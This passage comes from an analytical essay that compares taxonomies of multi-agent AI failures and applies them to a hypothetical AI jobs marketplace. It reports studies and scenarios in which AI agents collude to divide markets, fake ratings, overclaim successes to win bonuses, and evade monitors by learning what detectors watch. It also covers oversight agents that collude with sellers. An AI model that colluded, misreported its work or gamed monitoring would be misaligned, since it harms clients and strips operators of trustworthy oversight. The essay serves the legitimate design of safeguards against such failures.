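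Two analysts could disagree without either making a mistake if one classifies failures by the agents' goals and the other by their metrics. Suppose they label 100 failures and agree on 20 cases of miscoordination, 30 of conflict and 30 of collusion. The other 20 resemble the sales agents, and one analyst calls them all miscoordination while the other calls them all conflict. Then p_o is 0.8, p_e is 0.32 and κ is about 0.71.

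Nobody appears to have measured how well raters agree when applying Manheim's categories or those of Hammond and colleagues. The closest evidence comes from MAST, a taxonomy of failures in teams of language-model agents that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It divides 14 kinds of failure into three groups: problems with the system's specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Agreement between human experts who applied it reached a κ of 0.88.

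The agreement reported for MAST is high, but it probably overstates how well outsiders would agree, because the researchers developed the taxonomy through repeated rounds of measuring agreement. Many of MAST's categories also describe things a reader can find in a transcript, such as an agent that didn't check a result. The incentive labels and Manheim's categories more often require the reader to infer goals or expectations.

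Even a well-tested taxonomy can fit new cases poorly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied MAST to three failures by agent teams that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. One team abandoned a correct minority view under pressure to agree, and another did not check whether earlier evidence had any substance. Both failures clearly matched MAST categories. The third, in which agents settled on a midpoint, did not match any single category well.

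The operator of a large market would probably need AI models to label failures, and these models can also disagree. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a suite of tests for multi-agent systems, found that language models acting as judges may attribute the same failure to different causes even when given the same information and definitions.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give the same cases and the same amount of training to analysts who had not helped develop either classification. The scoring could follow *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of coordination failures among language models, which measured agreement among four expert annotators as a group and for each of the six pairs. The pairwise figures can show whether one annotator reads the definitions differently from the others.

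The choice of cases could determine the result. Most cases would fit none of Manheim's categories if the sample were mostly cartels, and none of the incentive categories if it were mostly swindles between agents with directly opposed interests. Analysts should therefore be able to answer "none", and the researchers should count those answers separately, because agreement that no category fits is only weak evidence that a classification works. The researchers should also score each of the seven risk factors separately, because an analyst can assign several to one case.

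Some of the cases should come from simulations in which researchers know every payoff. Shekkizhar and colleagues, for instance, could calculate that 73 of 175 valid contracts between buyers' and sellers' agents missed possible joint gains. Such outcomes meet the definition of conflict, so researchers could check the analysts' labels against a known answer.

The analysts would need the full record of each case, not just the result. In a dispute over poor service, two agents agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks of the outcome. But the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the problem, and it scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct.

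Researchers could measure the effect of the ambiguity between goal and metric by giving analysts different information. One group would learn what the sales agents' owner wants, another would learn how the owner scores the agents, and a third would see only what the agents did. If analysts agree often within each group but rarely across groups, the definitions are usable but need to specify whose objective counts.

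Agreement alone doesn't make a label useful, since analysts can agree on one that leads to the wrong remedy. In a simulation, researchers can test which remedy works. For the sales agents, they could rerun the market once with a message channel and once with both agents scored on total revenue, and see which change stops the poaching.

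## Which classification helps more in designing an agent economy

An operator can also fairly judge the two classifications by whether the remedies attached to their labels work. The operator has to decide how to measure success, which trading rules to set, how to treat identity and reputation, what agents may tell one another, and how to monitor them. Neither Manheim nor Hammond and colleagues wrote a guide to these decisions, so much of the advice an operator can draw from their categories is inferred. Newer research on agent markets partly supports and partly complicates that advice.

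### A jobs market with one metric

Suppose clients post jobs on a marketplace and AI agents bid to do them. Each week, the operator takes a reading by multiplying the number of completed jobs by the average client rating out of 5. In a normal week, agents complete 900 jobs with an average rating of 4.0, for a reading of 3,600. The ratings are accurate, so the reading equals the true value of the work, which is the number of jobs times their real average quality. The table compares this week with three in which something goes wrong.

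| Week | Jobs completed | Average rating | Metric | Real quality | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 900 | 4.0 | 3,600 | 4.0 | 3,600 |
| Fake ratings | 900 | 4.8 | 4,320 | 3.5 | 3,150 |
| Market division | 700 | 4.0 | 2,800 | 4.0 | 2,800 |
| Duplicated bids | 700 | 4.0 | 2,800 | 4.0 | 2,800 |

In the week of fake ratings, sellers use extra client accounts to praise themselves and put less effort into the work. The metric rises by 20% while the true value falls by 12.5%. Manheim's category of input spoofing fits this well. The incentive classification helps little at this stage, because an operator who sees the metric at a record high has no reason to ask whose interests clash.

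In the other two bad weeks, the metric is correct. In the market division week, rival sellers each keep to their own group of clients and charge more, and 200 clients withdraw their jobs. In the duplicated bids week, one contractor owns most of the agents, which all bid for the same 700 jobs and leave 200 others without an offer. Manheim's coordination failure covers the duplicated bids, but he has no category for sellers that divide a market successfully. In the incentive classification, the first case is collusion, which is remedied by less communication between the agents, and the second is miscoordination, which is remedied by more.

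The operator can tell market division from duplicate bidding by looking at the bids. If the sellers divided the market, each client got one offer, and the 200 lost clients refused theirs. If the agents duplicated bids, 700 clients got several offers and 200 got none. Looking for a better success metric would not have led the operator to this evidence, because the current reading already equals the true value.

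### The measure of success

The overoptimization classification is more useful for choosing a measure. An operator who expects spoofing will check ratings against something sellers can't easily fake, such as an inspection of randomly chosen jobs. If job quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 45 inspected jobs is usually within 0.3 points of the true average. That is easily precise enough to expose a rating of 4.8 for work that averages 3.5.

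Manheim's advice to limit optimization also applies. If clients see all sellers rated above 3.8 in random order, a seller gains nothing by faking a rise in its rating from 4.0 to 4.8. The drawback is that honest sellers gain less from excellent work.

Paying for quality is a more tempting remedy. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a market much like this one, in which language models either bid for jobs or skip a round to train a skill, and the platform chooses among the bids by price and reputation. When pay depended on the quality of the work instead of being a flat fee, clients' average utility rose from 0.31 to 0.66. The agents also trained more on average, though this effect varied with how the reputation system worked.

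But their simulation calculates quality exactly, and the agents cannot manipulate ratings. In the jobs market, an operator that paid 20 per rating point would pay 80 for an honest job rated 4.0 and 96 for a worse job with a fake 4.8. Linking pay to a measure therefore increases both the benefit of a good measure and the harm from a bad one.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) simulated the bad case with one personal agent working for one employer. A bonus for every success the agent claimed barely changed its real success rate (54.7%, compared with 54.4% without the bonus) but turned the employer's net gain of about 5,300 into a loss of about 3,200. The agent was designed to overclaim when it could, so the result illustrates the danger but doesn't show how common it is.

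The incentive classification also leads an operator to ask whose gains the measure leaves out. Jobs times rating ignores what buyers pay, as does the score in *Agent Bazaar*. If buyers needed the work at any price, sellers could divide the market and charge more, and the measure would stay at 3,600. An operator that asks which groups might gain from unwanted cooperation, and at whose expense, will probably think to record what buyers pay.

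### Trading rules

One basic rule determines whether sellers can see what others charged. When Chiu and colleagues published the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another, and late in the simulation winning bids averaged 61% of the client's budget instead of 71%. Clients paid less, but agents also trained less on average.

The same information can help a cartel. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, review how governments fight collusion and what might carry over to AI agents. They explain that sealed bids make a cartel less stable because a member can undercut the others without being detected immediately. In one European case, container shipping companies were signalling future price rises through public announcements, and regulators made them stop publishing non-binding price plans rather than fining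 them.

The two findings are compatible because published prices help competing sellers undercut their rivals but also help colluding sellers catch whoever undercuts. In the experiment by Bichler and colleagues, the pricing agents that kept prices high were those that could see their rivals' full price history. The right disclosure rule therefore depends on how the agents use the information, and an operator who starts from incentives is more likely to ask about this. The operator could also publish prices in one part of the market and seal them in another, then compare what clients pay.

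A designer can learn from the overoptimization classification that pushing prices down too far is risky. In Agent Bazaar, letting customers compare more firms bankrupted most of the firms. An operator can ease the downward pressure on prices by telling buyers' agents to give price less weight. In one test by Chiu and colleagues, agents prompted to plan strategically bid 62% of the budget when price dominated the client's choice, but 93% when reputation did.

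Rules on entry and capacity matter more for AI agents than for people, because one agent can do many jobs at once. In simulations of the same market with 100 randomly acting agents, the Gini coefficient of inequality (0 if all agents receive the same amount, close to 1 if one receives nearly everything) was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. The wider range of jobs gave more agents a niche. It should also make collusion harder, since cartels form more easily among a few sellers that meet repeatedly. However, a market of honest specialists can look much like one that sellers have agreed to divide among themselves.

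Idowu and colleagues also recommend admitting agents built on different models, citing a study in which this reduced collusion. In the market experiment in *Institutional AI*, however, pairs of sellers running on different models colluded about as much as pairs running on the same one, and the most collusive market in Lee's experiment mixed two models.

### Identity and reputation

A seller whose excellent rating is accurate may still have good reason to cheat. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a seller that can cheat and then start again under a new name. A better reputation brings the seller more business, which increases both what it would lose by cheating and what it could steal.

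Let *v* be the value of the work that clients entrust to the seller each period. An honest seller earns a fee of *f* × *v* every period, while a dishonest one takes θ × *v* once and then starts again with a poor reputation. β is the weight the seller gives to each period relative to the one before, so an endless stream of honest fees is worth *f* × *v*/(1 − β). In the simplest version of the model, where reputation changes very slowly, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if θ > *f*/(1 − β).

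In their numerical work, Gatta and colleagues set θ at 0.7 and *f* at 0.06. A seller entrusted with 1,000 per period can steal 700 once or earn 60 every period. If β is 0.95, the honest income is worth 1,200, so the seller does better to stay honest. If β is 0.9, it is worth 600, so cheating gains 100, ignoring the costs and earnings of a new identity. If a better reputation raises the amount entrusted to 2,000 per period, the gain from cheating doubles to 200.

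A stake, a deposit the seller loses if it cheats, can reverse this. Suppose the seller must deposit 20% of the value entrusted to it, and tying up the money costs it 2% of the deposit per period. With 1,000 at stake in each period and β at 0.9, cheating now yields 500. Honest income drops to 56 per period, worth 560, so honesty pays again. But the stake costs every honest seller about 7% of its fee.

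Gatta and colleagues found that cheating was generally profitable at fewer levels of reputation when offenders had to start again from almost nothing than when they kept a damaged record. An operator may therefore need to punish a seller that steals a client's deposit with more than a single bad review.

Manheim's classification doesn't explain this problem, because it can arise without a misleading metric. The rating can describe the seller's past conduct perfectly. The incentive classification puts the problem under commitment and trust. But Gatta and colleagues leave out manipulation of the ratings themselves, which spoofing covers. A seller that can fake a good reputation within days loses little by abandoning the old one. The operator therefore has to protect the ratings before it can rely on sellers' fear of losing a good reputation.

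The two concerns also lead to conflicting advice about names. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents pseudonyms that change over time, so that they can't form the stable partnerships a cartel needs, but reputation requires a record that stays with the seller. As a compromise, the operator could keep one permanent record per seller, show clients the rating and show rivals only the changing pseudonym. Exact figures, such as a rating of 4.63 from 212 jobs, might identify a seller, so the operator should show ratings in broad bands.

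The permanent record should identify the owner as well as the agent. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could replace a banned model with a slightly altered copy. Ownership also affects the diagnosis. Two agents that split clients between them are sharing work if they belong to one contractor, but may be dividing the market if they belong to rivals.

### What agents may tell one another

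A wrong diagnosis does the most harm in communication between agents. Manheim's diagnosis is that agents lack good models of one another, which is a reason to have them share more information. Sharing more would help the contractor's agents, but it would also help rival sellers agree on who serves which clients.

Idowu and colleagues suggest limiting messages to what the task requires and restricting free conversation. They note that these limits get in the way of useful cooperation and that agents may find other signals, such as the timing or order of their actions. The limits could also make it harder for an agent to report a cartel, so an operator that restricts messages between sellers should still let sellers message the operator.

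The operator can avoid part of the dilemma by coordinating the agents itself. In the simulated market of Chiu and colleagues, each agent submits a ranked list of jobs with a price for each. The platform offers each job to its best bidder. An agent that receives more offers than it can handle keeps the ones it ranked highest. The platform then offers the rejected jobs to their next-best bidders, and repeats this until nothing changes. This spreads agents that want the same job across their other choices without any messages between them.

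In the jobs market, such a procedure would probably fill many of the 200 unserved jobs if each agent listed enough alternatives. Rival sellers could still leave one another's clients off their lists. But sellers would lose their main legitimate reason to talk to one another, so any private channel between rivals would look more suspicious.

### Monitoring and penalties

The best test so far of rules that an operator enforces is the two-seller experiment in *Institutional AI*. Besides simulations with no rule and with a written ban, the experiment included 90 with a "governance graph", a public list of the states a seller can be in (active, warned, fined or suspended) and what moves it from one to another. A simple program, not a language model, checked the sellers' quantities for signs of collusion, and a second program issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit,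 and finally suspensions. Sellers could recover their standing by behaving competitively, and each round they read a notice about their status and what the programs were monitoring.

The collusion level, from 0 to 4, again depends on specialization and concentration. The researchers measured concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 0.5 for an even split between two firms and 1 for a monopoly. In the table, "excess" means the proportion by which a measure exceeded its competitive level, so 0 is fully competitive.

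| | No rule | Written ban | Governance graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average collusion level | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (level 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Excess specialization (more specialized firm) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

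The average collusion level dropped for all six model pairings. The weak effect of the written ban also fits a small experiment by Su, in which telling language models that their bonus and continued employment depended on success did not detectably improve their work.

Enforcement changed behaviour but did not prevent offences. The programs issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one penalty. The researchers' condition for deterrence is *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected size of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding for one round. If collusion earns a seller an extra 100 in a round and the operator penalises it a quarter of the time, the expected penalty has to be at least 400.

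This condition comes from thinking about incentives, but it has a Goodhart problem because a seller that learns how the detector works can lower *p*. If the operator catches collusion only 5% of the time, the necessary penalty rises to 2,000. In *Institutional AI*, the detector relied partly on concentration and specialization, which the researchers also used to score the result, and the notices told sellers what the programs were monitoring. Some of the improvement may therefore come from sellers avoiding the signs of collusion rather than collusion itself. Profits also fell by 16%, but this figure includes the fines, so the amount buyers paid would be better evidence.

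Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues with a similar weakness. A large enough penalty for charging more than the market average almost eliminated collusion among simple learning programs. But sellers that raised their prices together would all stay at the average, so more capable programs might escape the penalty.

Leniency, which rewards the first cartel member to confess, relies less on outside detection. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues discuss a version for pricing agents, proposed by Banerjee. The operator promises the first seller to abandon a collusive price that it will make up any revenue the seller loses if the others cut their prices to punish it. In theory, every seller rushes to be first, prices return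 to the competitive level, and the operator never has to pay. Idowu and colleagues note that in practice, agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. An operator could anticipate this cobra effect by treating the reward as a metric that agents will optimize.

### Checks that fail together

An operator that expects agents to game one check can add others. Su derives a limit on how much gaming can then succeed. If each check *k* catches a false claim with probability s_k, and the checks work independently, the probability that all of them miss it is:

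(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_K)

With three checks that each catch half of all false claims, at most 12.5% of claims (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) can be false and still profitable. Su assumes that the penalty for a detected false claim at least cancels the gain from making it.

The limit applies to the claims sellers submit, not the ones the operator accepts. If 40 of 100 ratings are fake, the three checks let through five of the fakes on average, so about 8% of the 65 accepted ratings are fake. If a seller submits only fake ratings, all of its accepted ratings are fake too. The operator therefore has to penalize whoever makes bad claims, as well as reject the claims.

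The calculation also depends on whether the checkers fail independently. If all three run on the same model and overlook the same fakes, they catch no more than one checker would, and 50% of fakes get through. If only two share a model, 25% get through. For a fake rating that gains a seller 70, the penalty needed to make cheating unprofitable on average also rises, from 10 if the checkers fail independently to 70 if they all fail together.

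Checkers can also collude with one another or with the sellers, for example if they earn more when more jobs pass inspection. The share of fakes that get through can then return to 50%, or go higher if the checkers deliberately approve fakes they would otherwise have caught.

A designer needs both classifications here, because Manheim's categories explain why one check is not enough, and the incentive classification explains when three checks are no better than one. The incentive classification also separates two causes of this problem that need different remedies. Errors that checkers share because they run on the same model are a network effect, and using different models should help. Checkers that profit from approving fakes are colluding, and the operator has to change what they earn. Idowu and colleagues also suggest rotating the overseers, as some regulators rotate staff to keep them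 from getting too close to the firms they supervise.

Su's simulation hardly tests the limit, because replacing a review based on several measures with a single success measure raised the share of false claims only from 11.5% to 11.7%. Su also notes that the limit applies to gaming the review, not to errors in the objective. For example, three perfect checks on whether ratings are genuine would not reveal that the operator's metric ignores prices.

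### The levers in *Virtual Agent Economies*

Tomašev and colleagues propose a wider set of tools for steering agent markets. The table matches each tool with the failure it mainly addresses and a problem it leaves open. Most of the matches are inferences from the two classifications.

| Lever | Main failure it addresses | Problem it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auctions with equal budgets | Conflict over shared resources | More capable agents still bid better |
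| Rewards for serving a public mission | Agents working at cross-purposes | Agents can collect the reward without serving the mission |
| Signed digital credentials | Information asymmetries | A credential is only as accurate as its issuer |
| Persistent identifiers | Lack of commitment and trust | An owner can create new identifiers |
| Proof that an account belongs to a unique person | Spoofing through fake accounts | Agents of different people can still collude |
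| Oversight agents | Collusion and spoofing at scale | Overseers can err together or collude |
| Partly sealed markets | The spread of any failure | The failure still harms those inside |

Proof of a unique owner seems like the most worthwhile safeguard for the jobs market. It makes fake clients harder to create and helps stakes and bans follow the responsible party. Tomašev and colleagues propose it mainly to stop people from using fake identities to claim more than their share of resources. Companies would need to provide a business registration instead.

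Credentials and identifiers are weaker when the records behind them are unreliable. In the proposed scheme, a marketplace could sign a statement about a seller's record, which a buyer's agent can check before trading. The signature proves who issued the statement but doesn't prove that the record is true. If the marketplace accepts a fake rating of 4.8 as real, it will sign it, and the seller can then use the signed rating in other markets.

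The auctions address fairness more than failure. Every user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency, and the aim is that nobody would prefer another user's purchases and remaining money to their own. Agents can use the currency to pay each other to give way, but rival sellers could also use it to pay each other to stay away from certain clients. An operator can't tell whether such payments help or harm until it has decided which cooperation it wants.

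Mission rewards are the design tool most exposed to overoptimization, because they direct an entire market toward one stated objective. Tomašev and colleagues also cite critics who warn that progress on one mission can harm another.

Sealing off part of the market is the only measure on the list that works without first diagnosing the failure, since it limits losses whatever the agents did wrong. This makes it a sensible default for a new market. However, Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single actor controls how closely an agent economy is connected to the ordinary economy, so operators may have to act together.

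### Which to use first

The argument for starting with overoptimization is that a bad metric can hide every other problem. In the week of fake ratings, an operator who relied on the ratings would have thought the market was doing well. The incentive classification also depends on good measurement, because judging whether the agents missed a better outcome requires knowing what they actually achieved. As a first step, inspecting 45 jobs takes far less effort than working out every seller's interests.

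The argument for starting with incentives is that even with a perfect metric, the operator may not know how to fix a failure. Both readings of 2,800 were correct, but the operator would still have had to guess whether to open or close a message channel. The operator also has to decide who may see prices, who may talk to whom and what happens to cheats before the market opens, when there is no data to check. These decisions may be hard to reverse once sellers have adapted to them.

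These arguments apply at different times, which favours using both classifications in sequence. While designing the rules, the operator should start with incentives by listing which groups it wants to cooperate and on what. Once the market is running, it should check the metric whenever the reading changes noticeably, including when it improves, before asking why the true value changed. Any new detector, penalty or reward is another metric that agents may learn to game, so it needs the same check.

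The order matters most when two failures occur together. Suppose the sellers divide the market and also fake their ratings. The reading is 700 × 4.8 = 3,360, only 7% below normal, and an operator might attribute this to a slow week. An inspection would show a quality of 3.5 and a true value of 2,450, which is 32% below normal. The operator would then have good reason to examine the bids and would find that each client was getting a single offer.

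If the operator had to choose only one, the incentive classification would probably help with more of the five decisions. It is more useful for designing trading rules and messages, and for understanding why a reputable seller might cheat. The overoptimization classification is better for choosing a measure of success, and monitoring needs both. The overoptimization classification matters more for a firm that owns every agent in its market. Such a firm can score all of them on its total profit, which removes most of the conflicts between them. Its main design problem is then to find a measure of profit that the agents can't distort.
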